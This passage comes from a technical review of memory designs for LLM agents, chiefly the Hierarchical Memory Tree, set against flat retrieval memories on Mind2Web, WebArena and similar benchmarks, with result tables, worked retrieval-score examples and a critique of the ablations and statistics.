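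On Mind2Web's cross-task split, AWM with GPT-4 got 45.1% of steps right, compared with 36.2% for MindAct, the original Mind2Web agent. But AWM also used Synapse's shortened pages and prompt format, which had produced most of Synapse's own gain. The comparison using GPT-3.5 is cleaner because AWM replaced Synapse's retrieved examples with routines, and step success rose from 30.6% to 34.6%.

It's less clear that the routines need to be abstract. A simpler version of AWM kept whole runs, after removing duplicates and actions that could not be executed. It scored 35.6% on WebArena, practically the same as the full system, and 43.4% on Mind2Web, 1.7 points below the full system.

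ReasoningBank has the strongest results of the four, and Ouyang and colleagues tested it alongside Synapse and AWM with the same backbone models. The table shows task success on WebArena without its map tasks:

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Synapse | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| AWM | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

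ReasoningBank also helped on Mind2Web's cross-task split, raising step success from 40.3% to 44.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 44.4% to 45.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of the advantage comes from failed runs. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ouyang and colleagues measured 46.5% success when ReasoningBank learned only from successes and 49.7% when it learned from failures too. Adding failures lowered AWM's success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because AWM treats every run as a procedure to follow. The language model that judged the runs was right only 72.7% of the time, but in simulations ReasoningBank performed about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

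These results and the simplicity of a flat store make a reasonable case for flat memory. Even a very plain version can help. One baseline in *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) was a list of summaries of past tasks, searched by embedding similarity. Compared with no memory, it raised WebArena success from 24.7% to 30.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 34.4% to 37.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it also improved results on the paper's three other benchmarks.

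The results are more mixed when one pool covers very different kinds of task. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) filled a single pool with runs from ten environments, including household tasks, database work and web browsing. Retrieval in the style of Synapse raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 28.8 to 39.2, but its performance on earlier environments fell by 7% on average as runs from later ones entered the pool. The effect on web browsing depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini improved from 14.7 to 39.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 48.1 to 34.3 and Qwen3-32B from 32.0 to 27.7.

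The flat pool may not be the cause of those losses. Qiu and colleagues' own system groups runs by their underlying workflow, yet with DeepSeek it scored 34.1 on web browsing, no better than Synapse. Past runs can evidently hurt a capable model even when they are grouped.

### Why a similarity search returns the wrong step

A similarity search compares subject and wording but not progress in the task, so it can rank a step from the wrong stage above the one the agent needs.

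Suppose an agent is on an airline's home page and has to book a flight to New York. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, and single numbers have no simple meaning. To keep the arithmetic visible, this invented example describes each text with just four: how strongly it concerns flights, New York, search forms and payment. The system searches with the task and a brief mention of the page, "Book a flight to New York; the page shows a search form", which has the vector (3, 3, 1, 0). The memory holds three steps:

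| Stored step | Vector | Cosine with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the flight to New York | (3, 3, 0, 2) | 0.88 |
| Type "Chicago" into the flight search form | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 0.44 |
| Type "sandals" into the shoe search form | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0.23 |

For the payment step, the calculation is

cos = (3·3 + 3·3 + 1·0 + 0·2) / (√19 · √22) = 18 / 20.4 ≈ 0.88

The agent needs the Chicago step, which shows how to fill in the form in front of it. But the payment step scores twice as high because it shares both "flight" and "New York" with the task. If the system retrieves only one step, the agent gets an example of paying for a flight it hasn't chosen yet. Retrieving two steps would include the right one, but the payment step could still mislead the agent.

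The ranking depends on the query as well as the store. If the agent first writes a thought such as "I need to fill in the flight search form for New York", with the vector (1, 1, 3, 0), the Chicago step scores 0.95 and the payment step only 0.39. This is essentially TRAD's method, and it shows that a flat store can return the right step. However, the shoe search now scores 0.90, almost as high as the step the agent needs. The method also depends on the thought being correct. An agent that wrongly concludes it has already chosen a flight will write a thought about payment and retrieve the payment step.

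Zhou and colleagues describe a similar mistake in practice. When the task was to search a parenting website for good sources of potassium for toddlers, Synapse retrieved trajectories about toys, children's books and organic dog food, which resembled the task mainly in that they involved a search. With these irrelevant examples in its context, the TRAD agent still wrote a useful thought about navigating to the right section. TRAD used that thought to retrieve steps from shopping sites in which someone opened a menu for babies or children, and the agent then clicked the correct link, "Toddler".

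In another of their cases, the task was to look up pollutants in New York City. Synapse retrieved three trajectories that also involved New York, but in two of them the user had chosen the city by clicking, whereas the current page required typing. Zhou and colleagues use the term "plausible examples" for records like these, whose instructions resemble the current task but whose solutions do not.

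The STRATA experiments suggest how much this matters. STRATA is a three-level memory that searches by content similarity, goal similarity, shared words, and tags naming the application, operation and object. With the full search, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 45.6% of WebArena tasks. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the search to content similarity alone, the agent completed 34.6%, about the same as with no memory. Most of the loss came from the tags, since removing only those lowered the score to 35.1%. Worse searches account for only part of the drop, because STRATA also uses the same similarity scores to decide which memories to merge and which to delete.

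### Agents copy what they retrieve

A wrong retrieval can do harm because agents tend to imitate what they retrieve. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested agents that drive, detect network intrusions and answer questions about health records, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following.

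That correlation isn't enough to show copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a more convincing experiment with the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the retrieved records had been causing new errors. When the agent stored all its runs, the gap between performance with and without the corrections also widened over time, because each copied mistake became another record to copy.

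The choice of what to store therefore has a large effect. Each agent in the table below started with the same 100 to 180 records, and the scores are the percentage of tasks it got right:

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
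| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. The strict filter in the last row worked best, but it relies on known answers, which an agent booking flights for a real user doesn't have. Xiong and colleagues intended the filter to stand in for a human checker.

Even after wrong runs were filtered out, some records matched a task well but led to outputs unlike the stored one, a problem Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. They track how well the agent performs each time it retrieves a record, and delete the record if the average is poor after several uses. With the strict checker, this raised the health-records score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the intrusion score from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the checker, the intrusion score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model misjudged some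 runs and deleted useful records. Filtering and deletion can both work without a hierarchy if the checker reliably tells good runs from bad ones.

Web agents also sometimes follow their memories too closely. On Mind2Web, AWM chose the right element more often than MindAct but had a lower action F1 (57.3 compared with 60.6, using GPT-4). *Agent Workflow Memory* attributes this to routines that steer the agent towards actions the current page doesn't call for. The problem is worse when the agent can run a whole routine as a single command. During a flight booking, for example, typing "New York" often opens a list of nearby airports, but a fixed sequence of actions continues without choosing one.

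Even a relevant record of a successful run can make an agent perform worse. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten past trajectories for each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1% with the small model Qwen2.5-14B, from 87.3% to 69.4% with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and from 78.4% to 59.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

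The problem was that the recorded trajectories used an older wording for some commands, which the agents copied and the current environment did not accept. After Li and colleagues corrected the wording in 19 of 877 lines, success rose to 82.1% with the small model and 88.1% with the larger one. Shortening the trajectories alone, from about 15,000 tokens to about 2,000, raised the small model's score only to 23.1%. With freshly recorded trajectories, the small model scored 79.9%, again better than without memory.

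The same thing can happen on the web when a stored click refers to an element number that no longer exists. Sorting the records by task or stage wouldn't prevent this, because the outdated command could be in the right branch. Placeholders like those in AWM address the problem more directly.

### Screenshots help with some errors and cause others

Overall success can hide the harm that a memory does, because it may prevent one kind of error while causing another. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, examined this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in applications such as office software and media players. Their agent used GPT-5.4-mini and worked from screenshots. They compared it with a version that also received full screenshots from relevant past runs, and had a language model label the errors in the failed tasks. One failure could have several labels:

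| Memory | Task success | Faulty plan or goal | Misread screen | Missed hidden operation | Misplaced click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Complete new system | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

With full screenshots in memory, the agent misread the screen slightly less often, but it clicked in the wrong place more often and missed far more hidden operations. These are operations the agent can't see until it does something else first, such as opening a menu. Choi and colleagues argue that the old screenshots reminded the agent what a task generally looks like, but that their many irrelevant details distracted it from the control it needed. The net gain was about seven of the 316 tasks.

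One of their examples is a task to add a "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a presentation. The settings are behind a small icon in the right sidebar. Without memory, the agent looked in the wrong menu. With a full screenshot of a similar task, it identified the right icon but clicked in the wrong place. It succeeded when the memory showed only the part of the screen around the icon.

Choi and colleagues' remedy, AGMem, crops each stored screenshot to the area that the action affected. To narrow the search, the agent divides its task into subtasks, and the system picks out past runs with similar subtasks before looking for individual steps that fit the current subtask and screen. A separate memory holds examples of mistakes that were corrected later in the same run, and the agent consults it when a detector reports an error.

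Cropping alone accounts for 5.4 of the 6.8 percentage points the complete system gained over full screenshots. The other two changes added only 1.4 points of task success, although misread screens fell from 68.3% to 32.3% of failures. Choi and colleagues credit this drop to the search by subtask, the part most like a hierarchical memory. But the complete system also added the memory of corrected mistakes, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The benefit may also be specific to desktop software. On 50 tasks from WebForge, a web benchmark, the agent succeeded at only 2% whether it used no memory, full screenshots or AGMem.

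### A stored procedure for the opposite goal

The worst retrievals lead the agent to do the opposite of what it should. Instructions for heating tin until it melts and for cooling tin until it solidifies share a material, much of their equipment and most of their wording. An embedding model can therefore rate them as very similar, even though following the instructions for one task makes the agent fail the other.

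Zhu and colleagues report such a case in ScienceWorld, a text world for simple science experiments. They tested Hermes, an open-source agent with a built-in flat memory, on a group of tasks about finding living things. An agent without memory solved these tasks, but Hermes retrieved a concrete procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly and ended in a state that the benchmark penalises. Its score was −100 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

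Hermes also did much worse than the agent without memory on ScienceWorld as a whole, scoring 48.3 against 75.7 with Flash. Zhu and colleagues take this as direct evidence that memory did harm. It's weaker evidence than the single case, because Hermes is a different agent framework and they didn't run it without its memory. The plain list of summaries, another baseline, scored 80.4 on the same tasks, so flat storage alone doesn't produce such failures. Hermes stored concrete steps that an agent could execute directly, which are more dangerous than a summary when the search retrieves the wrong entry.

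As a defence, STRATA links procedures whose operations are opposites, such as heating and cooling or creating and deleting. When the search returns one, the system also shows the other, with a warning not to confuse them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the links raised STRATA's ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7 and its ALFWorld score from 89.5 to 98.6. However, Zhu and colleagues supplied the pairs of opposites by hand, and the two pairs they name don't obviously cover the tasks about living things that Hermes failed.

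The links raised success on WebArena only slightly, from 43.8% to 45.6%. Few web tasks have an exact opposite, and STRATA created only two such links in 812 tasks. A web agent is more likely to retrieve a step that belongs later in the same kind of task, such as paying for a flight before choosing one, and a list of opposites doesn't cover that mistake.

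## The Hierarchical Memory Tree on Mind2Web and WebArena

Tan and colleagues built the Hierarchical Memory Tree (HMT) to keep web agents from retrieving steps that belong to another point in the task. HMT also removes site-specific element identifiers from the steps it stores. On both Mind2Web and WebArena, an agent with HMT scored higher than agents with flat memories. The gain on unfamiliar websites is fairly large, but the experiments don't separate the tree's effect from that of other changes. On WebArena, the small lead over Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) could be due to chance.

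### From a recording to a tree

The tree has three levels:

- *Intent*: a standard name for the task, plus its constraints. "I want to fly to New York" becomes the intent "Book a flight" with the constraint "to NYC".
- *Stage*: a part of the task, such as filtering the results, with a pre-condition ("Search results visible") and a post-condition ("Price filter applied").
- *Action*: an operation and a description of its target, which can include the element's role, label and position. For example, HMT stores "Click the 'search' button" instead of "Click #btn-123".

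HMT builds the tree from successful trajectories, with GPT-4 doing most of the work:

1. The model rewrites the instruction as an intent with constraints. A fixed output format helps to bring equivalent requests together under one intent.
2. It cuts the trajectory into consecutive segments.
3. The system checks that the segments cover the whole trajectory, keep its order, leave no gaps and are not too short. If a check fails, it merges neighbouring segments and checks again.
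4. The model names each segment and writes its pre-condition and post-condition.
5. For each action, it writes a description based on the element's label or the surrounding text, and the system discards the original identifier.
6. The system computes embeddings for the new entries so that it can search them later.

The checks in step 3 cover only the form of the segments, so a cut in the middle of choosing a flight would pass, as would a single segment containing the entire booking. Tan and colleagues don't report how well the stages match those a person would identify.

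Language models seem to divide web tasks more finely than people. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared plans by the small model GPT-5-nano with plans based on human annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. The human plans averaged 3.0 subgoals and the model's averaged 5.5. Of the model's subgoals, 29% matched nothing in the human plan. However, the model wrote its plans before starting the tasks, and dividing a finished recording is probably easier.

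The published algorithm also appears to create duplicate stages. Trajectories with the same intent share an intent node, but each adds its own stages beneath it. After ten flight bookings, the tree could hold ten versions of "Choose a flight", and a search for the best eight stages could return eight of them.

### How the agent finds its stage

At each step, HMT first finds the five stored intents closest to the current instruction. It then searches their stages with a query that combines the instruction, up to six recent actions and the 30 most salient elements on the page. Each stage g gets the score

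Score(g) = (1 − λ) · cos(q, g) + λ · CondMatch(g, o<sub>t</sub>)

where q is the query and o<sub>t</sub> the current page. CondMatch measures how many words the stage's conditions share with the summary of the page. It is a Jaccard similarity, meaning the number of distinct words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. Tan and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so the cosine has a weight of 0.7.

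Suppose an agent is looking at a list of flights. In this invented example, the checkout stage is closer to the query in meaning, but the browsing stage fits the page better:

| Stage | Cosine | Condition match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.589 |
| Browsing | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.638 |

The cosine alone would rank checkout first. The condition term reverses the order because browsing leads by 0.35 on conditions and trails by 0.08 on the cosine. A stage that trails on the cosine needs a lead on conditions at least 7/3 times as large to make up the difference.

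Real pages may rarely produce a condition match as high as 0.40. If 30 page elements contain 60 distinct words, a six-word condition scores only 6/60 = 0.10 even when all six words appear on the page. That adds 0.03 to the score, enough to overcome a cosine lead of about 0.04. Word matching also misses synonyms, so a page that lists "flights" does not match the word "results". Post-conditions also count, so a stage the agent has just finished can get a high score.

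The formula only shortlists the eight best stages for the Planner, a GPT-4 prompt that compares the page with each stage's conditions, picks a stage and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. *Skill-Pro* (2026) uses a similar pair of conditions for stored skills, one for when to start a skill and one for when to stop, and evaluates both against the current state.

If the best stage leads the next by less than 0.1 or has a confidence below 0.15, HMT retrieves more stages and the Planner chooses again. If the choice is still uncertain, the agent takes that step without memory. The 0.15 threshold may have no effect, because if the confidences of eight stages add up to 1, a best stage that leads by 0.1 is already above 0.21. Duplicate stages could also trigger the fallback unnecessarily, since equally good copies would get similar scores.

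After the Planner chooses a stage, HMT retrieves up to five actions from that stage as examples for the Actor, a second GPT-4 prompt. The Actor looks for an element on the current page that matches the stored description.

In one trace, the agent had to book a flight on Trip.com using memories from Expedia. The Planner confirmed that a list of flights was visible. The Actor rejected an advertisement that resembled the target but had the wrong role, then clicked the button to select the flight. The button's identifier was #new-btn-119 on Trip.com and #btn-sfo-136 in the Expedia recording.

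### Mind2Web: better steps, few finished tasks

On Mind2Web, Tan and colleagues built the tree from the training recordings. Each cell in the table below gives step success, then task success. All systems except the last use GPT-4.

| System | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, no memory | 36.2% / 2.0% | 30.1% / 2.0% | 26.4% / 2.0% |
| AWM, offline | 45.1% / 4.8% | 33.7% / 2.3% | 32.6% / 0.7% |
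| AWM, online | 43.6% / 4.0% | 33.9% / 1.6% | 35.5% / 1.7% |
| HMT | 48.5% / 4.6% | 39.7% / 3.2% | 37.1% / 1.9% |
| MindAct, fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL | 52.0% / 5.2% | 38.9% / 5.1% | 39.6% / 2.9% |

HMT's lead in step success was largest on the cross-website split, where it beat both versions of AWM by about six percentage points. This split best fits HMT's design, because the memory contains similar tasks from other websites. On the cross-domain split, where even the type of task is new, HMT led the online version of AWM by only 1.6 points. The online version learns from the test tasks as it works through them, while HMT's tree contained only training recordings.

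Tan and colleagues explain the smaller lead on familiar websites by saying that raw identifiers still work there. But AWM's routines use placeholders, so they don't depend on raw identifiers.

HMT still completed only 3.2% of whole tasks on unseen websites, or about six out of 177. The offline version of AWM completed about four, and a difference of two is far too small to show that HMT completes more tasks. If errors were independent, an agent with a step success rate of 39.7% would complete only about 0.1% of tasks of average length, so the few completed tasks were probably short or easy.

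The last row of the table comes from Deng and colleagues, who trained Flan-T5 XL, an open language model, on the Mind2Web training recordings in 2023. The HMT comparison does not include this result. Without any memory, the trained model got more steps right than HMT on two of the three splits and completed more tasks on all three. Comparing the two isn't quite fair to HMT, because training changes the model itself, while HMT can add a new recording without retraining. But both systems used the same recordings, and using them as a memory for GPT-4 did not clearly work better than training a model on them.

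The MindAct baseline with GPT-4 is also weak evidence. To save money, Deng and colleagues ran it on only 50 tasks per split, so its task success rate of 2.0% means it completed one task. They also gave it 10 candidate elements instead of 50.

The HMT paper's cross-domain table also gives the wrong element accuracy for MindAct. It lists 21.6%, which is MindAct's score with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, MindAct scored 37.1%, so HMT's lead on that measure is about 5 points instead of 21.

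### WebArena: a small lead over AWM

On WebArena, HMT builds its tree online. Tan and colleagues compared it there with AWM, with their own flat memory and with SteP, an agent that uses 14 workflows experts wrote for this benchmark. The task counts per site in the first column come from *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

| Site | SteP | Flat variant | AWM | HMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
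| Shopping (187 tasks) | 37.0% | 28.5% | 30.8% | 33.8% |
| Shop administration (182) | 24.0% | 25.8% | 29.1% | 34.1% |
| GitLab (180) | 32.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 37.6% |
| Maps (109) | 30.0% | 39.0% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Reddit-style forum (106) | 59.0% | 47.0% | 50.9% | 52.5% |
| Total | 33.0% | 32.1% | 35.5% | 38.7% |

The lead over AWM is 3.2 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, follows from the two success rates and the 812 tasks:

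√(0.387 × 0.613 / 812 + 0.355 × 0.645 / 812) ≈ 0.024

The lead over AWM has a standard error of 2.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +7.9 points. The 6.6-point lead over the flat variant has about the same standard error, and its interval runs from 2.0 to 11.2 points. The data therefore support a gain over the flat variant but not over AWM.

The uncertainty is probably larger than either calculation shows, because both assume that tasks are independent. Tasks from one template often succeed or fail together, and with an online memory, an early success affects later tasks. Tan and colleagues report no repeated runs, although Ye and colleagues stress that results can vary from run to run.

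However, HMT and the flat variant attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might have been more precise. *SKILL.nb* (2026), a paper on a different workflow memory, takes this approach. It describes rerunning AWM and other systems in the same software, reporting confidence intervals and applying a paired test.

The differences between sites are even less certain. Tan and colleagues attribute HMT's gains over AWM on GitLab and shop administration, 5.8 and 5.0 points, to the tree's ability to keep track of complex workflows, but each gain is only about as large as its standard error. On maps, HMT did slightly worse than AWM, by about one task out of 109. The researchers suggest that this is because maps depend on spatial coordinates and replaying raw trajectories works better there. But AWM doesn't replay raw trajectories either, and the flat variant, which comes closer to doing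 so, scored lower than HMT.

Tan and colleagues copied AWM's scores from *Agent Workflow Memory*, which used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the BrowserGym framework. They don't specify their own version of GPT-4, but it was probably a later one, because their standard retrieval baseline averaged 11,450 tokens of context per step and the June 2023 model's standard context window holds only 8,192. They also don't say how they decided which attempts had succeeded and should enter the memory. AWM used a language model's judgement. If HMT used the benchmark's own checker, it had more reliable information about which attempts had succeeded than AWM did, and more reliable information than it would have when booking flights for a real user.

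Differences in software can change scores by much more than 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues' AgentOccam completed 43.1% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and no memory of earlier tasks, compared with 16.5% for the plain agent they started from. They gained the 26.6 points by removing actions that confused the model, simplifying the pages, keeping only relevant parts of the task's history and letting the agent revise its plan. They also corrected some errors in the benchmark's checker, so their score is not exactly comparable with HMT's. Still, an agent could do well on WebArena without memory of earlier tasks, so memory systems need testing on equally good agents.

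HMT used fewer steps per task than AWM (5.2 vs. 5.9), which Tan and colleagues interpret as less wasted exploration. Fewer steps aren't always better, since AgentOccam averaged 9.0 steps and completed more tasks.

HMT also reduced the average context from 11,450 tokens with standard retrieval to 3,120, the time per step from 5.2 to 3.5 seconds and the cost per task from $0.38 to $0.11. These savings come mainly from replacing raw HTML with short descriptions, and a flat list of the same descriptions would probably save a similar amount. The figures exclude the model calls needed to build the memory.

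### Which part of HMT helps?

Tan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of HMT one at a time. The table gives step success on Mind2Web's cross-website split and task success on WebArena:

| Version | Mind2Web, cross-website | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full HMT | 39.7% | 38.7% |
| No confidence fallback | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| No pre- or post-conditions | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| No Planner | 35.8% | 33.5% |
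| Flat memory | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| Raw element identifiers | 12.4% | 34.5% |

Full HMT scores about 6.5 points higher than flat memory on both benchmarks, but the tree may not account for the whole difference. Tan and colleagues describe the flat variant as a list of steps searched by similarity "without utilizing the proposed stage-aware planning or semantic element descriptions", so it also lacks the Planner and the descriptions that replace identifiers. In the section on ablations, however, they describe the same variant as removing only the hierarchy.

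If the flat variant does lack the descriptions, comparing it with the version of HMT that uses raw identifiers better isolates the effect of the tree and Planner, because neither version has descriptions. On WebArena, the tree scored 34.5% and the flat list 32.1%. Chance could explain this 2.4-point gain, which has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

On Mind2Web, the same comparison is reversed, with the flat list scoring 33.2% and the tree 12.4%. Tan and colleagues cite the 12.4% as proof that raw identifiers don't transfer to new websites, but they don't explain why a flat memory without descriptions scored so much higher.

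One possible reason is that GPT-4 treated the flat list as loose examples and chose an element itself, while the Actor in the tree version tried to follow identifiers that didn't exist on the page. The baseline scores fit this explanation, since MindAct with GPT-4 and no memory got 30.1% of steps right on this split, close to the flat variant's score and far above the tree version's 12.4%. If this is what happened, the large drop shows the harm of following invalid identifiers and is not evidence for a hierarchy. The flat variant may also have kept some descriptive text, in which case the two ablations measure something different.

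A separate test of how often the agent could locate the right element supports using descriptions. Raw identifiers worked in 92.1% of cases on familiar websites but in only 12.4% on unfamiliar ones, where descriptions worked in 76.8%. Yet the full agent's element accuracy on unfamiliar websites was only 48.8%. The two measures probably cover different sets of steps, but the paper doesn't define the location measure precisely enough to reconcile them.

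The Planner accounts for more of the gain than the conditions do. Removing it lowered WebArena success by 5.2 points, leaving the tree only 1.4 points ahead of the flat variant. The benefit could come from giving GPT-4 an extra call to decide what to do next, whether or not the memory is a tree. Pairing the Planner with a flat memory would test this, but Tan and colleagues did not run that experiment.

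Removing the conditions lowered performance by 2.5 points on WebArena and 2.6 on Mind2Web. Removing the fallback lowered it by less than one point on each. On WebArena, both effects could be due to chance.

An agent can also match memories to the current page without a tree. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (Bi, Hu and Nasir, 2025) tested a memory called PRAXIS. Each entry contains the page before an action, the agent's goal, the action and the page that followed. PRAXIS first selects the entries whose pages overlap most with the current one, then ranks them by how similar their goals are. HMT instead starts with the task and then uses the page.

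Bi and colleagues tested PRAXIS on REAL, a benchmark of 112 tasks on copies of 11 websites, and repeated each task five times. PRAXIS raised average success across several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 40.3% to 44.1%. On tasks the agents could solve at least once, average steps fell from 25.2 to 20.2. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, retrieving more entries generally helped until the gain levelled off, which suggests that extra memories did little harm when their pages matched. The team works for Altrina and used the company's agent. They did not compare PRAXIS with a tree or with a search that ignored the page, so the results show only that page matching in a flat store can be useful.

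### When a stage filter pays

The most direct evidence that HMT improves retrieval is its Recall@5, the share of cases in which the right step is among the first five results. On Mind2Web's cross-website split, HMT reached 84.2% and the flat variant 65.8%. However, the memory contains no recordings from the test websites, and Tan and colleagues don't say how they determined which stored step was right for a new page.

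Their example of a flight search on TripAdvisor shows what a better search can change. On the results page, these were the top three entries from each memory:

| Rank | Flat variant | HMT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Place Order" (Expedia checkout) | Click an item that matches the query |
| 2 | Click "Add to Cart" (Expedia detail page) | Sort by price |
| 3 | Click a product title (Expedia search) | Go to the next page |

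HMT's Planner classified the stage as browsing and selecting, so all three of its entries fitted the page. The flat search found the right kind of step but ranked it third. Recall@5 would count this as a success, even though the agent would also receive two steps that could mislead it. A stage filter can therefore help the agent without raising recall.

When the Planner picks the wrong stage, however, the filter can exclude the right step. Let a be the probability that the Planner picks the right stage, r<sub>s</sub> the recall within that stage and r<sub>f</sub> the recall of a flat search. If the agent can't recover from a wrong stage, it finds the right step only when both the choice of stage and the search within it succeed. The filter then improves recall if

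a · r<sub>s</sub> > r<sub>f</sub>

With the flat variant's recall of 65.8%, the Planner needs the following accuracy to break even:

| Recall within the right stage | Stage accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65.8% |
| 95% | 69.3% |
| 84.2% | 78.1% |
| 75% | 87.7% |

Tan and colleagues don't report stage accuracy or say whether the 84.2% includes cases in which the Planner chose the wrong stage. If it does, HMT clearly passes the test, and the Planner must have chosen the right stage at least 84.2% of the time. If they measured recall only within the right stage, the Planner had to be right more than 78.1% of the time for the filter to improve recall.

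The requirement is lower when the agent can recover. HMT's fallback widens the search, and a wrong stage may happen to contain a useful step. If r<sub>w</sub> is the chance of finding the right step after choosing the wrong stage, the condition becomes

a · r<sub>s</sub> + (1 − a) · r<sub>w</sub> > r<sub>f</sub>

For example, if r<sub>s</sub> is 84.2% and r<sub>w</sub> is 30%, a stage accuracy of about 66% is enough. But the fallback works only when the Planner is unsure, so it can't help with a confident mistake.

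Aghzal and colleagues provide a rough idea of how well a model can judge stages. They had GPT-5-nano check whether web agents had completed their subgoals, and it agreed with human judgements in 41 of 50 cases, or 82%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 90%, a range that includes the break-even value of 78.1%. GPT-5-nano also only had to give a yes-or-no answer about one subgoal, while HMT's Planner has to choose among eight stages. The result therefore doesn't show that the Planner is accurate enough, and an HMT experiment needs to measure stage accuracy directly.

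### Two ways HMT fails

Tan and colleagues describe two kinds of failure but don't say how often either occurs. In the first, the description of an element is too vague. An agent on a social media site needed to load more posts, but the description it retrieved specified only text containing "more". The page had two such buttons, "Load more posts" and "Show more replies". The Actor scored "Show more replies" at 0.92 and "Load more posts" at 0.89, so it opened the replies to a comment.

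This error occurred because the stored description left out where the button sat in the page's structure, such as at the bottom of the feed and outside any comment thread. Leaving out such details allows a memory to transfer between websites. Including positions could distinguish the buttons, but a very detailed description might no longer fit a site with a different layout.

The other failure comes from a post-condition that is too strict. The agent clicked a confirmation button and a pop-up appeared, as it should have. But the stored post-condition required a new web address or a page reload, so the Planner marked the click as failed and the agent kept repeating it. During a flight booking, the same mistake could make an agent submit a form twice.

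In this case, HMT had removed the old element identifier but kept an assumption about how a website responds to a click. Pre- and post-conditions can therefore carry site-specific details into the part of the memory meant to be general. The resulting loop can't appear on Mind2Web, which supplies the next recorded page whatever the agent does.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. Aghzal and colleagues describe agents that entered a ZIP code and assumed they had finished, without checking the search result. In their experiments, agents often failed even when they knew what stage came next. With the subgoals from the human plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and in 10.4% of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times.

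## Memory stored by subtask in coding and app-control agents

HMT's Planner has to infer a web agent's stage from the page, but a coding agent can name the stage it is about to begin because fixing a bug follows much the same sequence each time. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory built around these stages.

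They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub. The agent receives a project's code and the text of an issue, then edits the code to fix the issue. The fix counts as working if it passes tests the agent can't see.

### One lesson for each subtask

Shen and colleagues argue that searching memory by whole task can return irrelevant results and miss useful ones. "Fix Login Button" and "Fix Login Timeout" sound alike, but the first usually concerns the interface and the second a server or database. "Modify Search Bar" sounds different from "Fix Login Button", yet both may need the same change to the code that responds to a click.

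Their memory sorts work into four categories: analyse the problem, reproduce the bug, edit the code and verify the fix. Each entry is a triple (z, d, e):

- z is the category.
- d is a description of the subtask, with an objective and some keywords.
- e is the lesson the agent drew from it.

The agent uses the memory as follows:

1. Before each subtask, the agent names the category and writes a description.
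2. The system sets aside every entry from the other three categories.
3. Among the remaining entries, it picks the one whose description is closest to the new one.
4. The agent receives that entry's lesson and works until it declares the subtask finished.
5. The same language model judges whether the subtask went well and writes a new lesson, which can be an approach to repeat or a mistake to avoid. It leaves out details such as file paths.
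6. The new entry goes into the memory immediately, and the agent names its next category.

In symbols, for a current subtask with category z<sub>k</sub> and description d<sub>k</sub>, the system retrieves

m* = argmax cos(E(d<sub>k</sub>), E(d<sub>m</sub>)), over all entries m with z<sub>m</sub> = z<sub>k</sub>

where E is the embedding model. The category is a hard filter, so an entry from the wrong category can't win however similar it is. In HMT, by contrast, matching conditions only add to a stage's score. The hierarchy is also very shallow, since each category contains an ordinary flat list.

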